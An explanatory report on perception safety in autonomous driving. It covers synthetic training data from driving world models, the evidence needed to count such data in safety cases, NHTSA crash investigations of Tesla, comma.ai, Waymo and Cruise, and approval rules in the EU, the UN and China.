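A driving *world model* is a generative model that has learned from video how road scenes look and change. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, describe how Nvidia uses such models to produce training data:

1. Software draws the lanes, signs and boxes for road users from a labelled recording as a bare video, seen from the car's camera.
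2. A language model rewrites the description of the recording for one of seven settings, such as rain, snow, fog or night.
3. A video model, which Nvidia adapted with about 20,000 hours of its own driving recordings, turns the drawing and the description into a realistic video.
4. A further model adds the views from the other cameras, and another can generate lidar data from the images or the map.
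5. A model that processes images and text discards videos with visible defects, about 3% of the total.

Because the video follows the drawing, the original labels still apply. Physical consistency is weaker than in the fog method, because the word "foggy" in a description doesn't specify a visibility in metres. The lidar model has learned to drop more points in rain, but its output and the image are not generated from a shared β. Nvidia also clips the shortest and longest lidar distances before training, which may remove some of the reflections that fog causes close to the sensor.

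The filter could remove difficult scenes as well as badly generated ones. Its instructions list disappearing objects as a defect, but a real car would also disappear from view as it drove into thick fog.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced its own world model, which generates both camera and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can control it with text, a road layout or driving commands, and it can convert dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would record. The examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, an elephant, and a pedestrian in a T. rex costume.

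These are demonstrations, and the announcement doesn't compare the perception system's errors on generated and real scenes. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The elephant scene shows why such a comparison matters. Genie 3 could learn from videos what an elephant looks like, but ordinary videos contain no lidar data. Waymo taught the model to produce lidar output in later training, which probably included few elephants, so the model has to extrapolate how strongly the animal's skin reflects the laser.

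### Does generated data improve a model?

Generated data can stand in for rare real scenes, but less well than many experiments suggest. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers often trained a model on synthetic data and then on real data, and compared it with one trained for half as long. With equal training time, a detector reached a mean average precision of 38.4% using only real nuScenes recordings, and between 35.4% and 38.1% with data from four earlier generators.

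Zeng and colleagues had more success by inserting new objects into real videos and using a world model to add shadows and reflections. The detector reached 38.7% when 420 of these samples were added to 28,130 real ones. At a higher image resolution and with three times as much training, the score rose from 43.1% to 44.5%. Pasting in the same objects without shadows or reflections did not change the score at that setting. The team tested on ordinary nuScenes scenes, so the results don't show how much the method helps with rare ones.

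Ren and colleagues did test on real recordings of bad weather. They trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips plus either generated clips or copies with simple image effects for rain, fog and night. For both of the lower rows in this table, they added one clip for each real one.

| Training data | F1 score in rain | F1 score in fog | F1 score at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
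| Real clips and simple image effects | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Real clips and generated clips | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

The simple effects account for about half of the improvement in rain and fog, and a third at night. Some of that may come from longer training, since adding clips lengthens each pass through the data. The difference between the lower two rows is the fairer measure of the world model's contribution.

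The benefit also shrinks with more real data. With 20,000 real clips, generated ones raised the lane detector's score in fog by only 2.4%. For detecting vehicles and other objects in fog, adding generated clips to 2,000 real ones raised average precision from 0.265 to 0.308, while using 20,000 real clips raised it to 0.418. A version with six cameras did slightly worse in fog when half of its training clips were generated.

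Mohamed and Huang's results are less encouraging. They trained detectors on 270,000 images from the Waymo Open Dataset, either clear or with added fog, and tested them on 1,140 images of real fog from Seeing Through Fog. The detector trained on clear images scored 6.5%, and the two trained on synthetic fog scored 6.3% and 5.9%. All three scores are very low, probably in part because the test images were taken on a different continent with a different camera.

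Training on some real fog raised the score to 25.5%. When the model had first been trained on synthetic fog, the score was lower, between 24.5% and 24.9%. With a learning rate ten times higher, the best of the models first trained on synthetic fog reached 26.1%, but the baseline seems to have been trained at the original rate, and the test set had only about 170 images. An older synthetic fog dataset gave a slightly better result, 26.7%, although people had judged the new fog more realistic in 93% of comparisons. How realistic images look to people is therefore a poor criterion even for choosing training data.

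### Does a model make the same errors on generated scenes?

Lim and colleagues built matched versions of real daytime drives. They located each drive in a digital twin of the district, replaced every vehicle with the most similar one from a library, and reconstructed the sensor positions. A generative model then made the simulator's images look real. They ran three detectors, all trained on real images, on each version of the same scenes:

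| Detector | Precision on real images | Precision on simulator images | Precision on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2% | 24.8% | 32.0% |
| DETR3D | 53.4% | 30.8% | 37.0% |
| PETR | 60.4% | 31.1% | 35.5% |

PETR is the best detector on real images by seven points, but DETR3D is the best on generated ones. A developer who used generated images to choose between them would have picked the wrong model, even for ordinary driving.

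Some of the loss comes from vehicles in slightly wrong positions, with the corners of their boxes off by more than half a metre on average. Even so, the drop is as large as many weather effects a developer might want to measure. If a model does badly on a generated rainy scene, the developer has to run it on a generated dry version too, or they may mistake the effect of the generator's errors for the effect of rain.

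The same experiment shows a difficulty with generating rare scenes. The generator produced useful images of these districts after training on 134 real clips recorded there, but there are no clips to train on for a condition that nobody has recorded.

Similar outputs on real and synthetic scenes don't show that generated data is an adequate substitute either, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compares which parts of the image matter most to a model's output in matched real and synthetic scenes. It identifies these parts by finding where a small change to the image shifts the output by a set amount. The comparison covers three models, which estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines.

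On 60 image pairs from streets that the ten generators had not trained on, agreement between outputs was almost unrelated to agreement between the image locations that the outputs relied on, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02. A lane model could therefore give the same output for both images while relying on the road markings in one and on the background in the other.

The method is itself uncertain, since for two of the three models, different ways of locating the decisive areas gave different rankings of the generators. The outputs also agreed poorly. On the main set of 96 pairs, the drivable areas for the standard generator overlapped by only 38% on average. The generator whose images differed most from their targets had the highest overlap, at 58%. Poor output agreement is reason enough for a developer to reject these generators for verification. Comparing mechanisms becomes useful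 once a generator passes that simpler test.

### The case for scenes that nobody can collect

Some scenes are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road in front of a car in thick fog, and others take too long to find. If a combination of conditions occurs once per 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 590 million miles to collect the 59 examples needed for a 95% claim. That is more than twice Waymo's driverless total. Lim and colleagues show how a developer might create such scenes from ordinary recordings, by editing a recording so that a car that was driving normally overtakes and stops. They describe this as exploratory.

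Supporters can also argue that a synthetic scene is better than no scene at all. Abbaspour and colleagues treat synthetic data as a way to fill gaps in real data, and cite Adver-City, a simulated dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Using accident reports at least ensures that accidents have happened on these layouts.

Critics object that a generator reproduces only what someone thought of or what its training data contained. Nvidia's seven settings have the same gaps as any other list of conditions. Waymo partly addresses this by using Genie 3, which learned from a much wider range of videos than a fleet could record. This helps with objects that are rare on roads but common in videos, such as elephants. However, an engineer still has to specify the object, and a condition that confuses a particular lidar may not appear in any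 video.

The objection rules out using generated scenes to estimate how many unknown conditions remain. It matters less for known conditions, where a developer mainly needs to know whether the model works under them.

### When a synthetic cell could count as evidence

A failure on a generated scene is useful even if the generator is imperfect. It gives the developer a *potential* triggering condition to confirm on real data. A success needs much more support before it can fill a cell in a safety case. At a minimum:

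- The condition has a physical value, such as a visibility in metres. The haze level in Hawkins's stop-sign example would not qualify until someone converted it.
- Image contrast, lidar points and radar echoes match real measurements under that condition.
- The finished model misses largely the same objects in matched real and synthetic scenes, counting only those close enough to matter.
- Neither the model nor the generator trained on the matched scenes, and the model did not train on other output from the same generator.
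- The developer repeats the comparison after changing the model or the generator.

The third requirement leads to a simple bound. The model can miss an object in a real scene either when it also misses it in the synthetic version or when it doesn't, so:

real miss rate ≤ synthetic miss rate + share of pairs with a miss only in the real scene

Suppose the model detects all of 368 independent pedestrians in synthetic scenes, and none of 368 matched real and synthetic pairs shows a miss only in the real scene. The synthetic miss rate and the rate of real-only misses are then each below 1% with 97.5% confidence. The real miss rate is at most their sum, so it is below 2% with 95% confidence.

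But a developer with 368 real examples of the condition could test the model on them directly. Synthetic data saves effort only if the matched pairs come from conditions that are easier to record than the one being tested. For dense fog, a developer could compare pairs at visibilities of 300, 200 and 150 m, use synthetic fog to forecast the miss rate at 100 m, and check the forecast on real fog. If the forecast holds, the developer has some reason to trust the synthetic result at 50 m. Evidence that the model relies on the same parts of the image in both versions would add to that trust, though Safaei and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate.

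A fog chamber, such as the 30 m long one that Mohamed and Huang mention, can also supply matched pairs. A car 25 m away in fog with 50 m visibility has the same contrast as a car 50 m away in fog with 100 m visibility, but the nearer car appears twice as large. A chamber this short can therefore be used to check the fog model but not the detection of small, distant objects.

### How often the scene occurs

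Generated scenes don't show how often conditions occur on real roads. Nvidia generates the same number of clips for each of its seven settings, so about 14% of the clips are foggy regardless of where the car will drive. A developer still has to find out how common fog is on those roads and weight the miss rate in fog accordingly.

Weather records help, but they give the hours of fog and not the number of people who cross the road in it. If fog covers 1% of hours and half as many people as usual go out in it, about 0.5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. Low sun may account for a larger share of encounters than of hours because it often coincides with the journey to work. A developer has to count these encounters in real driving.

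Real driving data also put an upper bound on how often a fleet meets scenes it has never seen. If a fleet has driven 271 million miles without meeting an elephant, its rate of meeting elephants is below one per 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. If admissible synthetic tests showed that the model misses at most one elephant in ten, it would miss an elephant less than once per 900 million miles on roads like those the fleet has driven.

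## What crash investigations and approval rules show

Developers generate synthetic data for hazards such as elephants because cars almost never encounter them. The perception failures that US regulators are investigating involve more ordinary conditions, such as low sun, dust and cars stopped in the lane. If most real failures are like these, developers would prevent more harm by properly handling the triggering conditions they have already listed than by searching for new ones.

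For this comparison, a condition is known if the developer or others in the industry had described it before the crash. This standard is easy to meet, because a developer can know that glare impairs cameras without knowing how much glare makes its own model miss a car 60 m ahead.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The most detailed public case is the investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Despite the name, the version under investigation is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise. It relies entirely on cameras.

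NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation, and four of these reports described Teslas that crashed after entering glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of the crashes killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

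On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes by then, with the number of deaths still at one. The document that opened the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six more recent incidents.

NHTSA also changed how it described the alleged defect. In 2024, it cited a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026, it cited a failure of Tesla's degradation detection system to recognise that visibility had impaired the cameras and to warn the driver appropriately. The newer wording concerns the monitor more than the camera model. Under that wording, a car could fail to detect other vehicles in fog without having the defect, as long as it warned the driver early enough.

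Tesla knew about this kind of condition well before the crashes. It installed the degradation detection system through a software update when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, presumably because it expected its cameras to have trouble seeing. CV-HAZOP had included overexposure from bright light in its checklist in 2015. Yet in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's replies, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

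The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and the update apparently would not have changed the other six. With only nine crashes, even if they were a random sample, the true share that the update could affect might be anywhere between about 7% and 70%.

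The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A developer with this problem can't learn much from its own failures because it can't identify them consistently.

NHTSA has not yet said that the defect exists. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026), published after an October 2026 crash, describes the investigation as ongoing. An engineering analysis is the final stage, and NHTSA usually decides within a year whether to seek a recall or close the case (Fortune, 2022). On that schedule, NHTSA would decide by March 2027.

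### What NHTSA asked Tesla

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, several of which read like an examination of a SOTIF argument. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), request 7 divides reduced-visibility conditions into overlapping groups:

| Conditions | What Tesla has to provide |
|---|---|
| May reduce FSD's ability to detect and project a path ahead | A description |
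| FSD recognises them and stays engaged | A description |
| FSD recognises them and disengages | A description, the severity at which it hands over, and the timing of each step |
| FSD cannot recognise them | A description |

Tesla can answer the last item only for conditions it has already discovered, so even a complete and honest reply would omit unknown weaknesses. The reply would still be valuable, because the driver gets no warning when a condition impairs the cameras and the monitor doesn't recognise it.

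Readers of ISO 21448 could also misread the letter, because NHTSA uses "triggering conditions" in a different sense. NHTSA says it wants to understand the "triggering conditions for the degradation detection system", meaning the conditions that set off the monitor. Fog that the monitor misses can be a triggering condition under ISO 21448, but not in NHTSA's sense.

NHTSA has asked how long FSD takes, after the obscurity first comes into view, to recognise it, to alert the driver and to disengage. At 65 mph, a car covers 29 m every second. If recognition takes two seconds and the driver needs another two to respond, the car travels about 116 m before anyone brakes.

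Request 8 requires Tesla to give the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with measures of severity such as visibility range. If Tesla doesn't have these figures, it can submit comparable test data. If it has neither, it must explain how and why it expects performance to differ from performance in ideal conditions. The answers could supply the thresholds that a label such as "fog" lacks.

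Request 15 is about dataset coverage. It concerns two versions of Tesla's visibility monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, NHTSA wants:

- the size of the training, validation and test sets
- the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in them
- the dates on which Tesla changed or expanded the data
- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases
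- ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that sets off the monitor.

Counts like these would expose an obvious gap, such as a training set with no dust, but would not show how many separate drives the foggy examples came from or whether any example combines dust with low sun. The ten examples are a useful but weak check on the labels, because even if all ten were right, up to about a quarter of the labels for that condition could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

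NHTSA also requires Tesla to list the changes it made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and to say whether missed cases became more common as a result. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The alert's design matters because a monitor that recognises glare does little good if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

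Other requests concern what Tesla tells the public. In one of 15 examples, chief executive Elon Musk answered a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Taken literally, this would put all weather inside the operational design domain, and Tesla would have to show that FSD is safe in all of it.

Tesla wrote that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. Tesla infers safety from exposure without any of the steps that could support the inference. The figure, about 200 million miles a day, is for the whole fleet, and FSD isn't driving all of those cars all of the time. Recording a rare scene also doesn't show that the model can handle it. The nine crashes happened in conditions that a fleet of this size must encounter every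 day.

NHTSA has also asked for Tesla's mileage in each driving mode for every month since July 2024, which would let it calculate crash rates for FSD as a whole. The request doesn't cover the miles FSD drove in fog or glare, which NHTSA would need to calculate crash rates in those conditions.

### Stopped vehicles

Cars using driver-assistance systems have been hitting stopped vehicles for years. Fortune (2021) reported on an earlier NHTSA investigation of Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles. The latest case involves comma.ai, which makes a device that people can install in cars they already own. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that controls speed and keeps the car in its lane.

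NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's openpilot on 21 September 2026 after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured 11 others. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, and its early review suggests that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

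The developer knew of this condition. Its website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the performance of its cruise control, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). Such a warning relies on the driver alone for safety.

It is too early to say whether openpilot missed the vehicles or detected them and failed to brake, because NHTSA still has to establish which hardware and software were active in each crash. In Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota with the device hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two people in the back of the Toyota died. The device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outsiders had modified.

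A similar crash involved Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a Ford in BlueCruise mode hit a Honda that had stopped on the road in San Antonio. The agency's later report on BlueCruise crashes, NTSB (2026), also lists alcohol-impaired driving, limitations of driver monitoring and deficiencies in Ford's implementation among the safety issues. A stopped car can thus be a known triggering condition in a crash that has several other causes.

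A less serious Tesla case shows that a developer can sometimes fix a known weakness after release. Smart Summon lets an owner move the car by phone, usually in a car park. NHTSA found nearly all the reported crashes caused only minor damage. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* describes one car that failed to detect the gate arm of a parking garage. Tesla released six updates to improve detection of blocked cameras, and others to reduce missed blockages in wet and snowy conditions. NHTSA then closed the case because incidents were rare and not severe. Learning from crashes after release is acceptable at walking pace but not at 65 mph.

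### Driverless vehicles

Official documents often leave out which part of a driverless vehicle's system failed, even though these failures ought to be easier to classify because there is no driver to make up for the system's errors.

In September 2025, a Waymo cab in Atlanta drove around a school bus that was dropping off students with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (Posky, *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident*). Waymo completed a software update by 17 November and filed a recall in December. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after the update, and on 6 November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy works.

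The update did not solve the problem, but it may have helped. Waymo's fleet was growing quickly, and if the cars met five times as many school buses afterwards, incidents would rise even if the rate per bus had halved. A stopped school bus is a known scenario with its own traffic law. NHTSA describes the cause only as a "software issue", so the cars may have missed the lights and the stop arm, or they may have detected them and then decided wrongly. In the second case, training the perception model on more recordings of school buses would not fix the problem.

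Waymo also recalled the software of about 1,200 robotaxis in May 2025 after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Thin objects are known to be hard for lidar to detect, although a planning error may have contributed in this case too.

The best candidate for a new triggering condition comes from a March 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a robotaxi from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, the rear section of the bus had blocked the view of the front section. The software kept predicting the front section's path and predicted that the rear would follow it, so it reacted too late when the rear slowed down. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles. Engineers know about articulated buses and occlusion, but Cruise had evidently not found this combination. The failure also involved both perception and prediction,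 so better object detection alone might not have prevented it.

| Case | Condition | Known or new | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD | Glare, fog, airborne dust | Known | Whether there is a defect, and how severe the conditions were |
| comma.ai | Stopped or slow vehicle in the lane | Known | Whether openpilot missed the vehicles, and the role of modified software |
| Tesla Smart Summon | Blocked cameras | Known | How many of the crashes a blocked camera caused |
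| Waymo, school buses | Bus with flashing lights or stop arm | Known scenario, cause unclassified | Whether perception failed at all |
| Waymo, barriers | Chains and gates | Known | Whether detection or planning failed |
| Cruise | Articulated bus with its front section hidden | New combination of known factors | Whether to count it as perception or prediction |

### Why crashes are a biased sample

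This table does not show that five in six failures involve known conditions. NHTSA defined the FSD case by reduced visibility, so all nine crashes necessarily involved conditions that had already been named. The case would exclude a crash caused by a strange paint pattern on a lorry on a clear day.

Familiar causes are also easier to identify. Investigators can see glare in a dashcam recording, but a texture that confuses one model looks ordinary. Suppose known and unknown conditions each cause half of all crashes, and investigators can identify the condition in 80% of known cases but only 10% of unknown cases. Known conditions would then account for 89% of explained crashes.

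In cars with driver assistance, drivers prevent most perception errors from causing crashes by braking. The errors that do cause crashes tend to occur when the driver fails too. Fog and low sun are common-cause conditions because they impair both cameras and human sight. An unusual object in good light may confuse the model just as often, but the driver can steer around it. Low sun would then appear more often in crash records, relative to unusual objects, than in the model's errors. For a driverless car that relies on the same model, unusual objects could be the greater danger.

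Reporting adds more bias. Tesla accounted for 2,308 of the more than 2,600 crashes involving Level 2 systems that carmakers had reported since 2021, according to Newsday, which attributes this mainly to Tesla's dominant share of such vehicles. Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes, and one whose cars send back little data can report fewer crashes than its cars have had. The NTSB criticises the lack of federal requirements for data recording and finds that manufacturers are not sufficiently aware of crashes involving partial automation.

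The public also sees only part of what companies report. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further deadly crashes in federal records, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn about them. Drivers' accounts don't reliably fill this gap. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends.

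### Monitoring after release

ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release. For this, developers would need to record each failure's severity, the condition that caused it, the software version, and the distance driven in that condition. They would also need records of near misses and of a random sample of drives on which no alarm went off.

The NHTSA reporting order covers crashes, so it can provide only a small part of this. NHTSA has proposed a three-year extension of the order. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the extension. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, objects to the growing burden and considers NHTSA's forecast of 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year too low. If the forecast is too low, reading the reports by hand will become harder, and consistent labels for the conditions will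 matter more.

### What approval rules require

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually examines them after something has gone wrong. In the EU and many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it.

The European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 in August 2022 to set EU rules for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, both from faults and from hazards that arise without a fault. The latter hazards include missed detections and the effects of fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, so they largely overlap with those SOTIF covers. Authorities audit the manufacturer's analysis and safety management, and test the vehicle in traffic scenarios. After release, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events.

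As adopted, the regulation limited approvals to small series, which for cars means 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In March 2025, the Commission announced plans to relax this limit, starting with automated parking.

These rules don't apply to supervised FSD, because it is driver assistance. At least twelve EU countries allowed it on that basis by December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026), while the NHTSA investigation was still running. Approval for the whole EU requires votes from 15 member states that together have 65% of its population.

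The UN regulation on automated driving systems would give many countries a common basis for approval. A UN working party agreed on a draft in January 2026, and the responsible forum was due to vote on it in June. If the forum adopted it then, the regulation could enter into force in early 2027. Under the draft, manufacturers have to present a safety case, run a safety management system that authorities can audit, pass track and road tests, and monitor their vehicles in service. Triggering conditions belong in the safety case, where the manufacturer has to argue that the evidence covers them.

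China issued GB/T 43267, its national version of ISO 21448, in 2023. It has developers follow the same steps as the ISO standard. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it isn't an approval rule by itself. It gains force when an authority refers to SOTIF, as China's industry ministry did in November 2023 for a pilot programme with Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles.

None of the three sets a numerical threshold for dataset coverage, whether in images, filled cells or kilometres per condition. The closest is a risk figure in the EU regulation, which mentions one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this criterion, a fleet averaging 30 mph would have to drive about 900 million miles without a death, more than three times Waymo's driverless total. No manufacturer could do that before approval, so the authority has to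 judge an argument based largely on analysis and tests.

Before approving a car, an authority could request the information NHTSA requested from Tesla after nine crashes: detection distances in fog and glare, the conditions the car cannot recognise, and the number of examples supporting each claim. Requiring a fixed number of recordings would be a poor rule because a manufacturer could meet it with images of a single street.
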